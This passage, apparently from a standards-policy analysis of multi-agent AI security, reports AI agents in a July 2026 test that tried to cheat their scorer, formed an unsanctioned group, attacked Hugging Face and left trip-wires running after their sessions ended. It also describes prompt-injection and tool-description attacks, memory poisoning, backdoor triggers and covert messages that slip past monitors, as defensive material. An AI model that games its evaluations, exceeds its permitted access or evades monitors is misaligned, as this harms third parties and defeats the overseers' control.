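However, the emphasis on cooperation leaves a gap. Hodjat told the workshop's public session about a consumer's agent that negotiates with the agents of three travel companies. The agents must exchange messages, but their interests conflict, and the consumer does not want to reveal too much to the companies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes the concept paper's examples as uses within an organisation. An overlay built around such examples would probably be of limited help to the consumer.

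As of early December 2026, NIST had published neither its single-agent nor its multi-agent overlay. It had aimed to take one use case at a time and to publish a first draft for comment early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. By January 2026 it had released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers tasks such as credit scoring and screening job applications. NIST lists no later draft on its project page. The project therefore supports treating single-agent and multi-agent systems separately, but it provides little evidence about which to standardise first.

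The IETF has reason to start with interactions between agents, because its protocols govern what passes between parties. In a July 2026 session, speakers from Nokia, China Mobile and Huawei proposed describing how agents interact and deriving protocol requirements from those descriptions, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The six patterns they presented included a single agent, an orchestrator directing several agents, and a long-running task that pauses for authorisation. China Mobile also supports X.S-AIA, so at least one company is pursuing both starting points.

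## When secure agents form an insecure system

Requirements for single agents protect a multi-agent system only if the agents stay secure once an operator connects them. Joining components into a system, called composition, preserves some of their properties. For example, if no agent in a group has an internet connection, the group has none either. But composition often fails to preserve confidentiality, even with only two agents.

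### A leak between two agents

Suppose agent A handles complaints for an online shop. It may read customer files and message its colleagues, including other agents, but it cannot contact anyone outside the company. Agent B answers email from couriers and suppliers. It may write to outsiders but may not read customer files. A committee could set one requirement for each:

> To prevent agent A from disclosing customer files, the mail server shall refuse any message from agent A to an address outside the company. To prevent agent B from disclosing customer files, the file store shall refuse any request made with agent B's credentials.

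Both agents pass their tests. Then a courier asks B why a customer missed a delivery. B asks A, which looks in the file and replies that the customer is in hospital, and B tells the courier. The mail server and the file store have enforced their rules and nobody has attacked either agent, but the customer's medical details have left the company.

The two requirements control who can open the files and who can write to outsiders, but not what A may tell B. A rule against copying files would not be enough, because A can disclose their contents in its own words. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common failure when an agent with access to sensitive data produces a summary or plan that a less privileged agent then uses.

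Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured leaks of this kind in 485 scenarios without an attacker, varying the number of agents and how they were connected. The two-agent design had no additional agents to leak to, but in larger designs the rate of disclosure to additional agents reached 52.2%. The overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so a test that measured only that rate would have missed the change in who received the information. With the connections held fixed, changing the software framework made leakage vary 150-fold. An assessor therefore cannot judge a system from a diagram of its connections and has to test it while it runs.

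### Noninterference

Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1980s, when governments wanted to keep secret and unclassified information on the same computer. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had proposed a property called noninterference, which Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, explain for a system with "high" users, who may see secrets, and "low" users, who may not. The system satisfies noninterference if removing everything the high users put in would make no difference to what the low users see. In symbols, for every sequence of inputs *w*,

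low(*w*) = low(purge(*w*))

where purge(*w*) is the same sequence without the high users' inputs, and low(...) is the output that low users see in response. If the equation always holds, low users can learn nothing about the high inputs, however carefully they study the output.

This definition only makes sense for deterministic systems, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way. For less predictable systems, researchers used a looser version called deducibility security, which requires that nothing low users see lets them rule out any possible sequence of high inputs.

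Daryl McCullough of the US company Odyssey Research Associates studied whether such properties survive composition in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). The report he co-wrote with Brackin and others gives a counterexample with two machines, P and Q. P receives secret messages and sends its own at unpredictable times. At some point it publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it has sent and received in total. The announcement reveals nothing about the messages P received, because P could always have sent one more of its own. Q works the same way, except that it stops when another machine tells it to.

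An engineer now connects the machines so that P's secret messages go to Q and Q's go to P. Both machines count all of these messages. If no secret message arrives from outside, their totals match and they make the same announcement. If P announces "odd" and Q announces "even", a low user can conclude that at least one secret message came from outside. Each machine's own messages had concealed the ones it received, but they no longer do so once the other machine counts them too. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that it is not difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

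McCullough's solution was a stronger property called restrictiveness. Call two states of a machine "alike" if they differ only in secret information. A restrictive machine has to meet three conditions:

- It accepts any input at any time, so that a refusal cannot give anything away.
- If it is in either of two alike states and receives inputs that look the same to low users, it ends up in alike states.
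- From alike states, it can produce outputs that look the same to low users, and its states remain alike afterwards.

Q breaks the second condition. If a secret message arrives just before the order to stop, Q has no time to send a secret message of its own, so the one it received changes Q's public announcement.

McCullough (1990) proved in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that restrictive machines form a restrictive system when connected. The proof compares two runs of the connected system that start in equivalent states, following one message at a time. If the sender produces a message in one run, it can produce output in the other that looks the same to low users. The receiver therefore gets inputs that look the same to those users and ends up in equivalent states in the two runs. Since the sender's states also remain equivalent, the same argument applies to the next message.

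Another solution is to restrict how the components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback, so that nothing one component sends can come back to it through another. P and Q have feedback because each sends messages to the other. Most pairs of agents that hold a conversation also have feedback.

The leak between agents A and B is much cruder than the one between P and Q. P and Q each met a demanding rule about what outsiders could infer, but A and B only had rules about access. A single-agent rule forbidding A to send information from customer files to anyone who may not read those files would have stopped the leak. A single-agent standard can therefore make groups of agents more secure if it regulates where information goes as well as who can open it.

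Nobody can realistically prove that an LLM obeys such a rule, since anything A writes after reading a file may reflect the file. However, Brackin and colleagues show that a component needs no such proof if the system around it lets it receive only from its own level or below and send only to its own level or above. Even a malicious program cannot leak secrets under these conditions. In the shop, ordinary code could stop A from messaging B once A has opened a customer file. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, the FIDES system does something similar by labeling data and tracking the labels as an agent works. It blocked every policy violation in AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests.

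The drawback is that B could no longer query A about whether a complaint had been settled, even though the answer might be harmless. Most companies would want exceptions, and each exception needs its own check.

### Experiments on attacks and faults

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list ten types of threat in multi-agent systems. The leak from A to B belongs to the type they call privacy and information integrity. In collusion, agents coordinate secretly, perhaps by hiding messages in ordinary text. Swarm attacks use many agents to overwhelm a target, and heterogeneous attacks split a harmful task among agents with different skills and safeguards. In a cascade, a failure spreads from one agent to the next. Agents may also evade oversight, exploit other agents' resources or get into conflicts that leave everyone worse off. The last two types, physical attacks and the manipulation of people,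 don't require multiple agents, but multiple agents can make them worse.

The list deliberately includes threats that researchers have not yet widely observed, so it is a useful checklist for a committee but a poor guide to priorities. The paper also calls security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional". That is too sweeping if it means that no security property survives composition, because restrictiveness does.

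Three experiments from 2026 give a better idea of what happens when one agent or message goes wrong. The first resembles the example of A and B but adds an attacker. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator, an agent that divides up work, directed a database agent and an email agent. The database held a public table and a private table with employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when working for a user authorized to see it.

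The attacker had no right to read the private data but could add text to the public table. When an authorised user asked an ordinary question, the database agent might read the attacker's text, fetch the private data and get the orchestrator to have the email agent send it out. The researchers ran each of five models 3,000 times, with different attacks, questions and database sizes. All except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data in response to at least one attack. The database agent was using an authorised user's rights, so access control did not fail. Because one successful attack was enough to count a model as vulnerable, the result shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

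In the second experiment, a compromised agent tried to change other agents' goals. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an ideology to spread by private message. They counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the ideology. A harmful ideology, AI supremacy, spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune. Benign ideologies, such as a love of whales, spread more easily.

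Infected agents rarely did anything seriously harmful. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents infected with the supremacy ideology tried to probe the surrounding network in one of 20 trials. The researchers describe the risk as "real but currently limited", and a short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. The warning is easy to add, but like other defences inside the model, it should not be the only one.

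The connections between agents clearly affected how far the ideology spread. Few agents adopted it when the infected agent could message only one other agent, which then had to pass it on. This suggests that limiting who can message whom slows the spread of attacks.

But the third experiment found a benefit in having more connections. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examined faulty and undelivered messages, without an attacker. The faults ruined about 97% of otherwise successful runs when agents worked in a sequence or a hierarchy, but only 37% to 62% in a flatter design. The flatter design had an extra direct branch that could deliver the information an agent needed when the usual route failed.

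The same extra channel can therefore make a system more reliable and less confidential, so a requirement to minimize the number of channels would be too simple. A company might reasonably use two channels for delivery times but only one for medical details.

### The July 2026 incident

Researchers connected the agents in these experiments on purpose, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate formed a group by themselves. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

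Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They looked for a way to trick the software that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. However, the group did not find a general way to trick the scoring during the period METR studied.

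Many of the agents were trying to cheat before they found each other, so this was not a pure case of secure agents forming an insecure system. It still shows that it can be dangerous to assume that agents are isolated. Anyone who estimated the risk from what one agent could do alone would have underestimated what the group did.

An operator can make this mistake without deliberately connecting any agents. Agents that merely share resources count as a multi-agent system, so a company that starts a thousand agents on the same equipment, each intended to work alone, may have one without knowing it. A single-agent standard should require operators to declare whether their security case depends on isolation and, if so, to test it. An assessor could use one agent's credentials to leave a harmless marker everywhere that agent can write, then check whether any other agent can read it.

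METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so commercial agents may be less likely to behave this way.

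### Requirements for the whole system

Some requirements make sense only for a group of agents. The four below refer to two agents, A and B, and their wording is illustrative.

| Subject | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted channels | The operator's systems shall block any exchange of information between agents that are not on its list of permitted pairs | The assessor uses each agent's credentials to leave markers in messages, files and shared services. The system passes if no unlisted agent can read them |
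| Combined permissions | No chain of permitted channels shall lead from an agent that can read customer files to one that can write to outsiders, unless a check outside the agents controls what leaves the company | The assessor traces every such chain and sends an invented customer record along it. The system passes if the record never leaves the company |
| Shared memory | The memory store shall return an entry only to agents that may read everything its author had read | The assessor uses A's credentials to read a customer file and save a summary, then requests the summary with B's credentials. The store passes if it refuses |
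| Group-wide halt | On one authorised command, the operator's systems shall stop every agent in the group and hold all undelivered messages and scheduled tasks | The assessor gives the command while the agents are passing work to each other. The system passes if nothing acts after the stated time limit |

The list of permitted channels has to cover shared services as well as messages. Developers have few ready-made tools for enforcing it. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that current frameworks filter what enters and leaves a system but cannot restrict messages between its agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite the same benchmark's finding that auditing only the final output misses 41.7% of privacy violations. Even a complete list does not control what agents say over a permitted channel. If agents can hide information in ordinary sentences, monitoring may not detect it, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues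 recommend designs that limit the harm from undetected attacks.

The requirement on combined permissions treats connected agents as one agent with all their permissions. An assessor can draw each agent as a point and each permitted channel as an arrow. If a path of arrows leads from an agent that can read customer files to one that can send outside email, the files can leak. Ten agents can have up to 90 one-way channels, which are too many to check reliably by eye but easy to check by computer. The assessor has to repeat the check after every change. If the shop forbids messages between A and B but later adds a scheduling agent that exchanges messages with both, the route reopens even though A and B haven't changed. The same applies to spending, since agents that each stay within their own limit can overspend together.

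A strict ban on such paths would prevent useful work, so it is important to check what leaves the company. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that considers whether each recipient may see a piece of information. It reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%, about as much as removing all sensitive information did, but it kept 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% under full removal. A rate of 29.25% is far too high for medical records. Almost all of the remaining leaks occurred because the filter did not recognise the information as sensitive.

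The shop can sometimes avoid having to recognise sensitive text by having A give B only a case number and a status chosen from a fixed list, such as "redeliver" or "return to sender". Ordinary code would check the format, and B would never receive the medical details. This works for routine answers but not for unusual questions, which a person might have to handle.

Shared memory lets information spread between agents without any of them sending a message. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can retrieve sensitive data from other agents' stored reasoning. Explicit privacy instructions are not enough to prevent leaks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites leakage rates of roughly 40% when agents given such instructions summarised meetings between several parties. The requirement in the table therefore bases access to an entry on what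 the agent that wrote it had read, so that the store does not have to interpret the text. But an agent that has read many files can then share very little of what it writes, even when the text is harmless. Starting the agent afresh for each task would reduce this problem.

Giving each agent a stop button does not guarantee that the whole group can be halted. In the July incident, according to METR, some agents set up automatic "trip-wires" that sent information to the message board after the agents' own runs had ended. Stopping those agents would not have stopped the trip-wires. The halt command also needs protection, because anyone who steals it can shut down all the company's agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, says more generally that central control may make a system easier to observe but can also increase the damage when the control fails.

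### SG17's drafts on calls and group behaviour

X.S-AIAI, SG17's draft on agents' calls to other agents and tools, comes closest to covering permitted channels. China Mobile, CAICT and Ant Group support it. SG17 plans to define a standard workflow for calls and a set of core security capabilities. ITU says existing standards lack systematic requirements for all participants in a call and do not deal with permissions that change during the call.

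X.S-AIAI could also address combined permissions, but only if its workflow carries restrictions from one call to the next. If it checks each call separately, the leak in the shop could still occur, because B is allowed to ask A a question, A is allowed to answer, and B is allowed to email a courier. A label on A's reply that B's email tool had to obey would link the three steps. ITU says that the standard should cover the "entire invocation", which could include such labels but does not guarantee them. Shared memory may fall outside the draft unless the editors treat the memory store as a tool. The published summary does not mention a halt.

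XSTR.magAI-behavior is a planned technical report on controls for the behaviour of "single or multiple" agents with several objectives. It covers emergent behaviour, which arises from a system as a whole, and misaligned behaviour, which departs from what people intended. SG17 bases it partly on a mathematical correspondence between one agent that weighs several criteria and a group that makes a collective choice, where the ranking of options under each criterion corresponds to one voter's ranking.

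A group of agents can have inconsistent preferences even when each agent's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three agents rank delivery routes X, Y and Z. One prefers X to Y to Z, another Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the group always switches to a route that a majority likes better, it will never settle on one. This is known as Condorcet's paradox, and it illustrates why an assessor cannot predict a group's behaviour just by checking that each agent is consistent.

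The report could help committees understand incidents like the one in July, in which agents with similar aims began to pursue them together. But because it is a technical report, it is unlikely to contain requirements that assessors could enforce.

Two other SG17 drafts could fill some of the gaps. One covers the interfaces through which software uses AI services and includes "combination control", which may limit which abilities a caller can use together. The other gives guidelines for orchestration frameworks, the software that starts and coordinates agents. A group-wide halt would fit well in these guidelines, although SG17's summary does not mention one.

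ITU expects to finish X.S-AIAI in the first quarter of 2028, about a year after the single-agent draft. If both dates hold, a developer will be able to show in 2027 that agents A and B each meet SG17's single-agent standard, while SG17 is still preparing its requirements for calls between them. SG17 could reduce the risk by adding a requirement about where an agent may send what it has read to the single-agent draft.

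## Security across an agent's lifecycle

A payments agent that an assessor approves in March may have a different model, two more tools and six months of stored memories by September, even if its operator has not changed any code. Lifecycle security addresses this by assigning security measures to every stage of an agent's life, from design to retirement. It makes up most of ITU's technical level.

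One-time approval means deciding, before an agent starts work, that it is secure enough to use. Lifecycle security includes this decision and adds rules about which changes cancel the approval, who watches for them, and what the operator must do when it switches the agent off. Even an agent that never changed would need repeated checks, because attackers keep finding new methods. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

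### ETSI's baseline standard

The main published standard on this subject is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted it in December 2025 as an upgrade of TS 104 223. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw conflicting national standards. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) traces the text to a set of guidelines and a code of practice, both from the UK government.

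The standard has 13 principles in five phases. Four principles belong to design, five to development, one to deployment, two to maintenance and one to end of life. Nine of the 13 therefore fall in phases before anyone uses the system, which suits a product that changes little after release better than it suits an agent. The imbalance is smaller than this count implies, though, because some provisions listed under development apply later, such as one requiring operators to tell users before updating a model.

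ETSI assigns nearly all the duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. For the payments agent, the AI company that trained the model and the software firm that built the agent around it are both developers. The company that pays its suppliers through the agent is the system operator, and its finance department, which controls the ledger, may be the data custodian. One organisation can hold several roles. ETSI also names end-users and "affected entities", mostly as people to inform and support.

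Provision 5.1.2-6 is the most useful for agents. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions "required for functionality", and to assess the risks of those permissions. The payments agent could create payments but not change the company's contact details at the bank. This limit is harder to apply to a general office assistant, which might one day need almost any permission. Its designers would have to list its tasks before an assessor could say which permissions are excessive.

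The provisions on monitoring are weaker. Under 5.4.2, operators must log system and user actions, but analysing the logs is only recommended. An operator can therefore meet the requirement without reading the logs. This may do little harm with a chatbot, whose users see every answer, but an agent can act for weeks without anyone checking what it does.

EN 304 223 never uses the word "agent", and its definition of an AI system lists outputs such as content, recommendations and decisions, but not actions. The standard still covers LLM-based agents because its scope includes generative AI, but it seems to have been written with other products in mind. ETSI's examples for the accompanying guide include a fraud detector, a law firm's research tool and a hospital chatbot. Of these, only the chatbot, which gives advice and schedules appointments, comes close to being an agent.

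Cadzow's *EN 304 223* (2026), presented at an ETSI conference in October 2026, describes the standard as a baseline for agentic AI. That seems fair if agents must also meet further requirements. Many companies and experts would probably prefer this approach to a separate set of rules. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on agent security in March 2026, and the first takeaway in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) is to extend the existing regime instead of building a new one. ETSI plans a further report on the risks of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.

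ITU's closest equivalent is X.2211, "Security requirements for AI systems", formerly X.sr-AI. SG17 "determined" it in June 2026, meaning that it considers the text mature enough for governments to review before a final decision. Determination does not guarantee approval. At the same meeting, SG17 approved ten texts under this procedure but did not approve another, on digital watermarking. SG17 has scheduled its next full meeting for January 2027, so X.2211 will probably remain a draft until then.

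### From design to retirement

ETSI's phases can also be used to organise requirements for agents, but those requirements must cover what agents add to ordinary software. The five requirements below are illustrative. "Operation" replaces ETSI's term "maintenance" because most of the new risks in that phase come from the agent's work rather than its upkeep.

**Design.** An agent with too many permissions might use any of them after a successful prompt injection, whereas an ordinary invoicing program will not use its extra permissions unless it has a bug or somebody breaks in. NIST's request for comments, in the Federal Register (2026), mentions two older practices that organisations already apply to agents: least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, and zero trust, which means verifying every request, even one from inside the network.

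> To limit what an attacker can do through the agent, the bank's interface shall carry out only the operations that the agent's designers have listed. The assessor uses the agent's credentials on a test account to request every operation the interface offers. The interface passes if it carries out only the listed ones.

**Development.** A developer can read a supplier's source code, but nobody can reliably find a hidden fault in a trained model, such as one an attacker planted through the training data, by reading its numbers. ETSI therefore requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. It also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

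Agents also depend on text that steers the model, such as tool descriptions and the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. Changing one sentence of this text can affect an agent's behavior as much as changing its code.

The release system shall block any version of the agent whose model files, system prompt or tool descriptions differ from the tested ones. To check this, the assessor changes one sentence in a tool description after testing and then attempts a release. The system passes if it blocks the release.

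**Deployment.** Operators can connect new tools to an agent after the agent is approved, and the tools themselves can change. In April 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack with an MCP server that supposedly offered a random fact of the day. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts that the server later changed its tool description to instruct the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. The agent did this through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so asking the user to approve the malicious tool would not have prevented the attack.

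ETSI requires developers and operators to address the risks of any new or updated setting, at every stage of the lifecycle. An operator can do this for its own changes but may not know that a tool's provider has changed the tool's description.

> To prevent a tool from redirecting the agent after approval, the agent's code shall compare each tool description with the approved copy before the model receives it and disconnect the tool if they differ. To test this, the assessor alters the description of an approved test tool. The code passes if the new text never reaches the model.

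This check would stop the WhatsApp attack, but not a tool that keeps the same description and starts sending hostile replies. Against such a tool, the operator still depends on the limits set at the design stage.

**Operation.** Memory poisoning survives a restart, unlike many faults in ordinary software. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent retrieves a false "fact" weeks after it was planted, in unrelated tasks.

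ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. For memory, this requires knowing when the attack began, and it erases every useful entry written since then. Deleting only the false entry can fail because the agent may have written other entries based on it.

> So that a planted fact can be removed, the memory store shall record which documents and earlier entries the agent had read when it wrote each entry. On command, the store shall delete every entry that depends on a named source. To test this, the assessor gives the agent an invoice with a false account number, lets it work for a day, then orders the store to delete every entry that depends on the invoice. The store passes if none remain.

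**Retirement.** When developers or operators decommission a system, ETSI requires them to securely delete "applicable data and configuration details", but it does not mention credentials. A login key may count as a configuration detail, but deleting the agent's copy does not stop the bank from accepting another. An agent can also leave behind scheduled tasks, like the trip-wires that outlasted some agents in the July 2026 incident. The operator should keep the audit logs, however, because a dispute over an old payment may arise after the agent is retired.

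Every service that accepted an agent's credentials shall refuse them from the moment the agent is retired, so that no one can use its authority. The assessor keeps a copy of the credentials and tries them at each service. The services pass if they all refuse.

### Attacks by lifecycle stage

A committee can check requirements like these against a list of known attacks. In November 2026, NIST published a draft of such a list, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It classifies attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covered attacks on predictive and generative AI. NIST (2026) says the new draft focuses on agents, and has added a separate index of attacks on them. The draft is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary, not to set requirements, and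 is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

An attack made at one stage of the lifecycle may do its harm at a later one. The table sorts attacks on the payments agent by stage, as NIST does, but the examples and their placement are illustrative.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | When the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data teaches the model to obey a secret phrase | Development | Operation, when an invoice contains the phrase |
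| A tool's provider changes its description | Deployment or operation | The next time the agent loads the description |
| Hidden text in an invoice diverts a payment | Operation | During the same task |
| A forged email plants a false account number in memory | Operation | Weeks later, when the real supplier sends an invoice |
| A former employee uses a retired agent's credentials | Retirement | Immediately |

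When an attack takes effect after a delay, defenders have a second chance to stop it. If a developer misses the poisoned data, the payment service can still refuse the transfer months later. Hidden text in an invoice takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, so the protection has to work while the agent is acting.

A committee cannot rely on this taxonomy alone, because stealing credentials, as in the last row, is an ordinary computer crime that requires no attack on machine learning. NIST's request in the Federal Register similarly separates the risks that agents share with other software from those that come from their models, and a lifecycle standard has to cover both.

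### Runtime security

Runtime security consists of checks made while the agent acts. For example, when the model proposes a payment, code outside the model intercepts the proposal before it reaches the bank. The code compares the recipient and the amount with the operator's rules, then allows the payment, refuses it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision.

The code needs to check running totals for each supplier and each day, as well as each action separately. If it only checked that each payment was no more than 5,000 euros, an attacker could obtain 98,000 euros through twenty payments of 4,900.

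Attempts to manipulate agents while they work are common enough to plan for. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of prompt injection in outside content rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures measure attempts rather than successful attacks, and they may not be typical. But an agent that reads thousands of documents will probably encounter some attacks.

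ETSI's provisions on operation cover logging and monitoring but do not require a mechanism for blocking actions. ETSI defines "guardrails", meaning preset limits on a system's behaviour, but mentions them only among the things developers should document. Its general duty to design systems that withstand attacks may imply blocking some actions but does not specify which. A log can help a company recover a diverted payment, but recovery may fail.

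Monitors need protection too, because an agent that can edit its monitor's settings could switch the monitor off, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists validating and securing monitors separately from monitoring. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take, so runtime checks that detect only signs of an attacker would miss the incidents it describes.

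SG17's planned X.aaia-sec, on autonomous agents, treats runtime as a separate phase from the initial phase and observation. China Telecom, China Mobile and ZTE submitted the idea in May 2026 in *Proposed new work item on X.aaia-sec* (2026). Judging by their names, the initial phase covers preparation before the agent starts, runtime covers controls on what it does, and observation covers monitoring and recording its behaviour. If so, the draft would separate blocking a payment from logging one, which ETSI's standard does not do clearly.

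None of the three phases is named for retirement, so the drafters have no obvious place for a rule on old credentials. Skills that an agent acquires while it runs need the same checks as those it had at the start. SG17 could ensure this by sending each new skill through the initial phase before the agent first uses it.

### A silent model update

Suppose a company approves its payments agent in March. In June, the model's supplier replaces the model with a newer one under the same name and tells nobody. The agent's code, system prompt, tools and permissions stay the same. The release check from the development stage cannot detect the change, because the model runs on the supplier's computers, so the company has no file to compare.

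Some of the March approvals survive. An approval lapses if its evidence depended on the model's behaviour, but not if the assessor bypassed the model:

| Approval in March | Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service refuses unlisted accounts | The assessor sent requests with the agent's credentials | Stands |
| The agent usually ignores hidden instructions | The assessor tested the old model with hostile invoices | Lapses |
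| The agent may pay invoices under 500 euros alone | The old model made few errors | Lapses until the new model has passed the same tests |
| The freight company accepts the agent's messages | A credential identifies the company that runs the agent | Stands, unless the credential also vouches for the model |

Controls outside the model therefore limit damage and save work, because the company can keep relying on them while it retests the rest. But even these approvals depend on the original threat analysis. The company also needs to review that analysis, because a more capable model may find a route to the bank that nobody thought to test in March.

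The software firm that built the agent needs notice first, followed by the company that operates it. Within the company, the manager who set the 500-euro limit has to know, because the evidence for that limit is gone. Any assessor whose certificate covers the whole agent also has to know. Employees who use the agent should be told before they rely on it again. The freight company needs to know only if it relied on a statement about the model.

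EN 304 223 leaves a gap in this chain of notices. It requires developers to notify operators of security updates, and operators to tell users before updating a model. But no provision clearly requires a supplier to announce other updates, and an operator that isn't told about an update cannot tell its users. The standard only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and retest it, and that they help operators evaluate changes, for example through early access or versioned interfaces. AI News describes the retesting as a "requirement", but the standard uses "should", which marks a recommendation.

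The supplier could therefore probably make the silent update and still claim conformity, as long as it had tested the new model in some way before release. The word "major" adds to the problem, because a supplier may consider a small change in how the model reads tables minor, even though it could affect which account an invoice-reading agent pays.

A further requirement could close much of this gap:

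To prevent an untested model from using an approved agent's authority, the supplier shall give every changed model a new version number and include that number in each of the model's replies. The agent's code shall not start a payment based on a reply with an unapproved number. To test this, the assessor connects the agent to a test server that returns an unapproved number. The code passes if it starts no payment.

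The test covers only the agent's code. The company still has to trust the supplier to change the number, unless it can obtain independent evidence of which model is running. It could send the model the same test invoices every day and compare the answers. This might reveal a large change, but an LLM's answers can vary without any update, so small changes would be hard to distinguish from chance.

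Keeping the old model forever is not safe, since the update may fix a serious weakness. ETSI requires operators to deliver security updates, which can change how an agent behaves. The company could accept an urgent update immediately but reduce the agent's authority until the tests are complete. The agent would still read invoices and prepare payments, but an employee would have to approve each payment.

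## Testing agents against a security requirement

Before a company restores its updated payments agent to full authority, someone has to check that the agent still meets its requirements. Conformity assessment means checking by test, audit or certification that something meets a standard. The developer, a customer or an independent laboratory can do it.

Some security requirements are no harder to test for agents than for other software. A payment service that refuses unlisted accounts will keep refusing them unless someone changes the code or the list. Requirements on the model's behaviour are harder to test because the model may resist a hidden instruction in one run and obey it in the next. Attackers also keep rephrasing their instructions until one works, and the supplier may replace the model after the test. The test therefore measures how often particular attacks succeed against a particular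 version of the model, and the standard has to define which success rates are acceptable.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

Suppose hidden text in an invoice diverts a payment in 2% of attempts. An attacker can send 100 such invoices. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

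The attacker may not need 100 invoices. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that a single poisoned web page or document can work repeatedly, on several agents, with no further effort from the attacker. A standard should therefore count how often agents read hostile text rather than how many hostile texts an attacker writes.

An assessor who sees no successful attacks cannot conclude that the attack success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of seeing no successes in 300 trials. After 300 trials without a success, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

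The assessor needs about 5,800 trials without a successful attack to bring this chance down to 5% with the same confidence. However, a good agent that gives in only once in 10,000 attempts would fail this test about 44% of the time, so it might be better for a standard to require more trials and allow a few successful attacks.

Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others almost impossible, so repetition helps less than the average rate implies. An attacker who learns from each failure could still succeed more often than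 the formula predicts.

Dependence between trials also weakens the assessor's evidence. Running ten hostile invoices 30 times each gives 300 trials but little information about an eleventh invoice, so the 1% limit would be too optimistic.

### How the attacker changes the result

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the effect of a better attacker. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. In each scenario, the agent came across text containing harmful instructions while doing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time.

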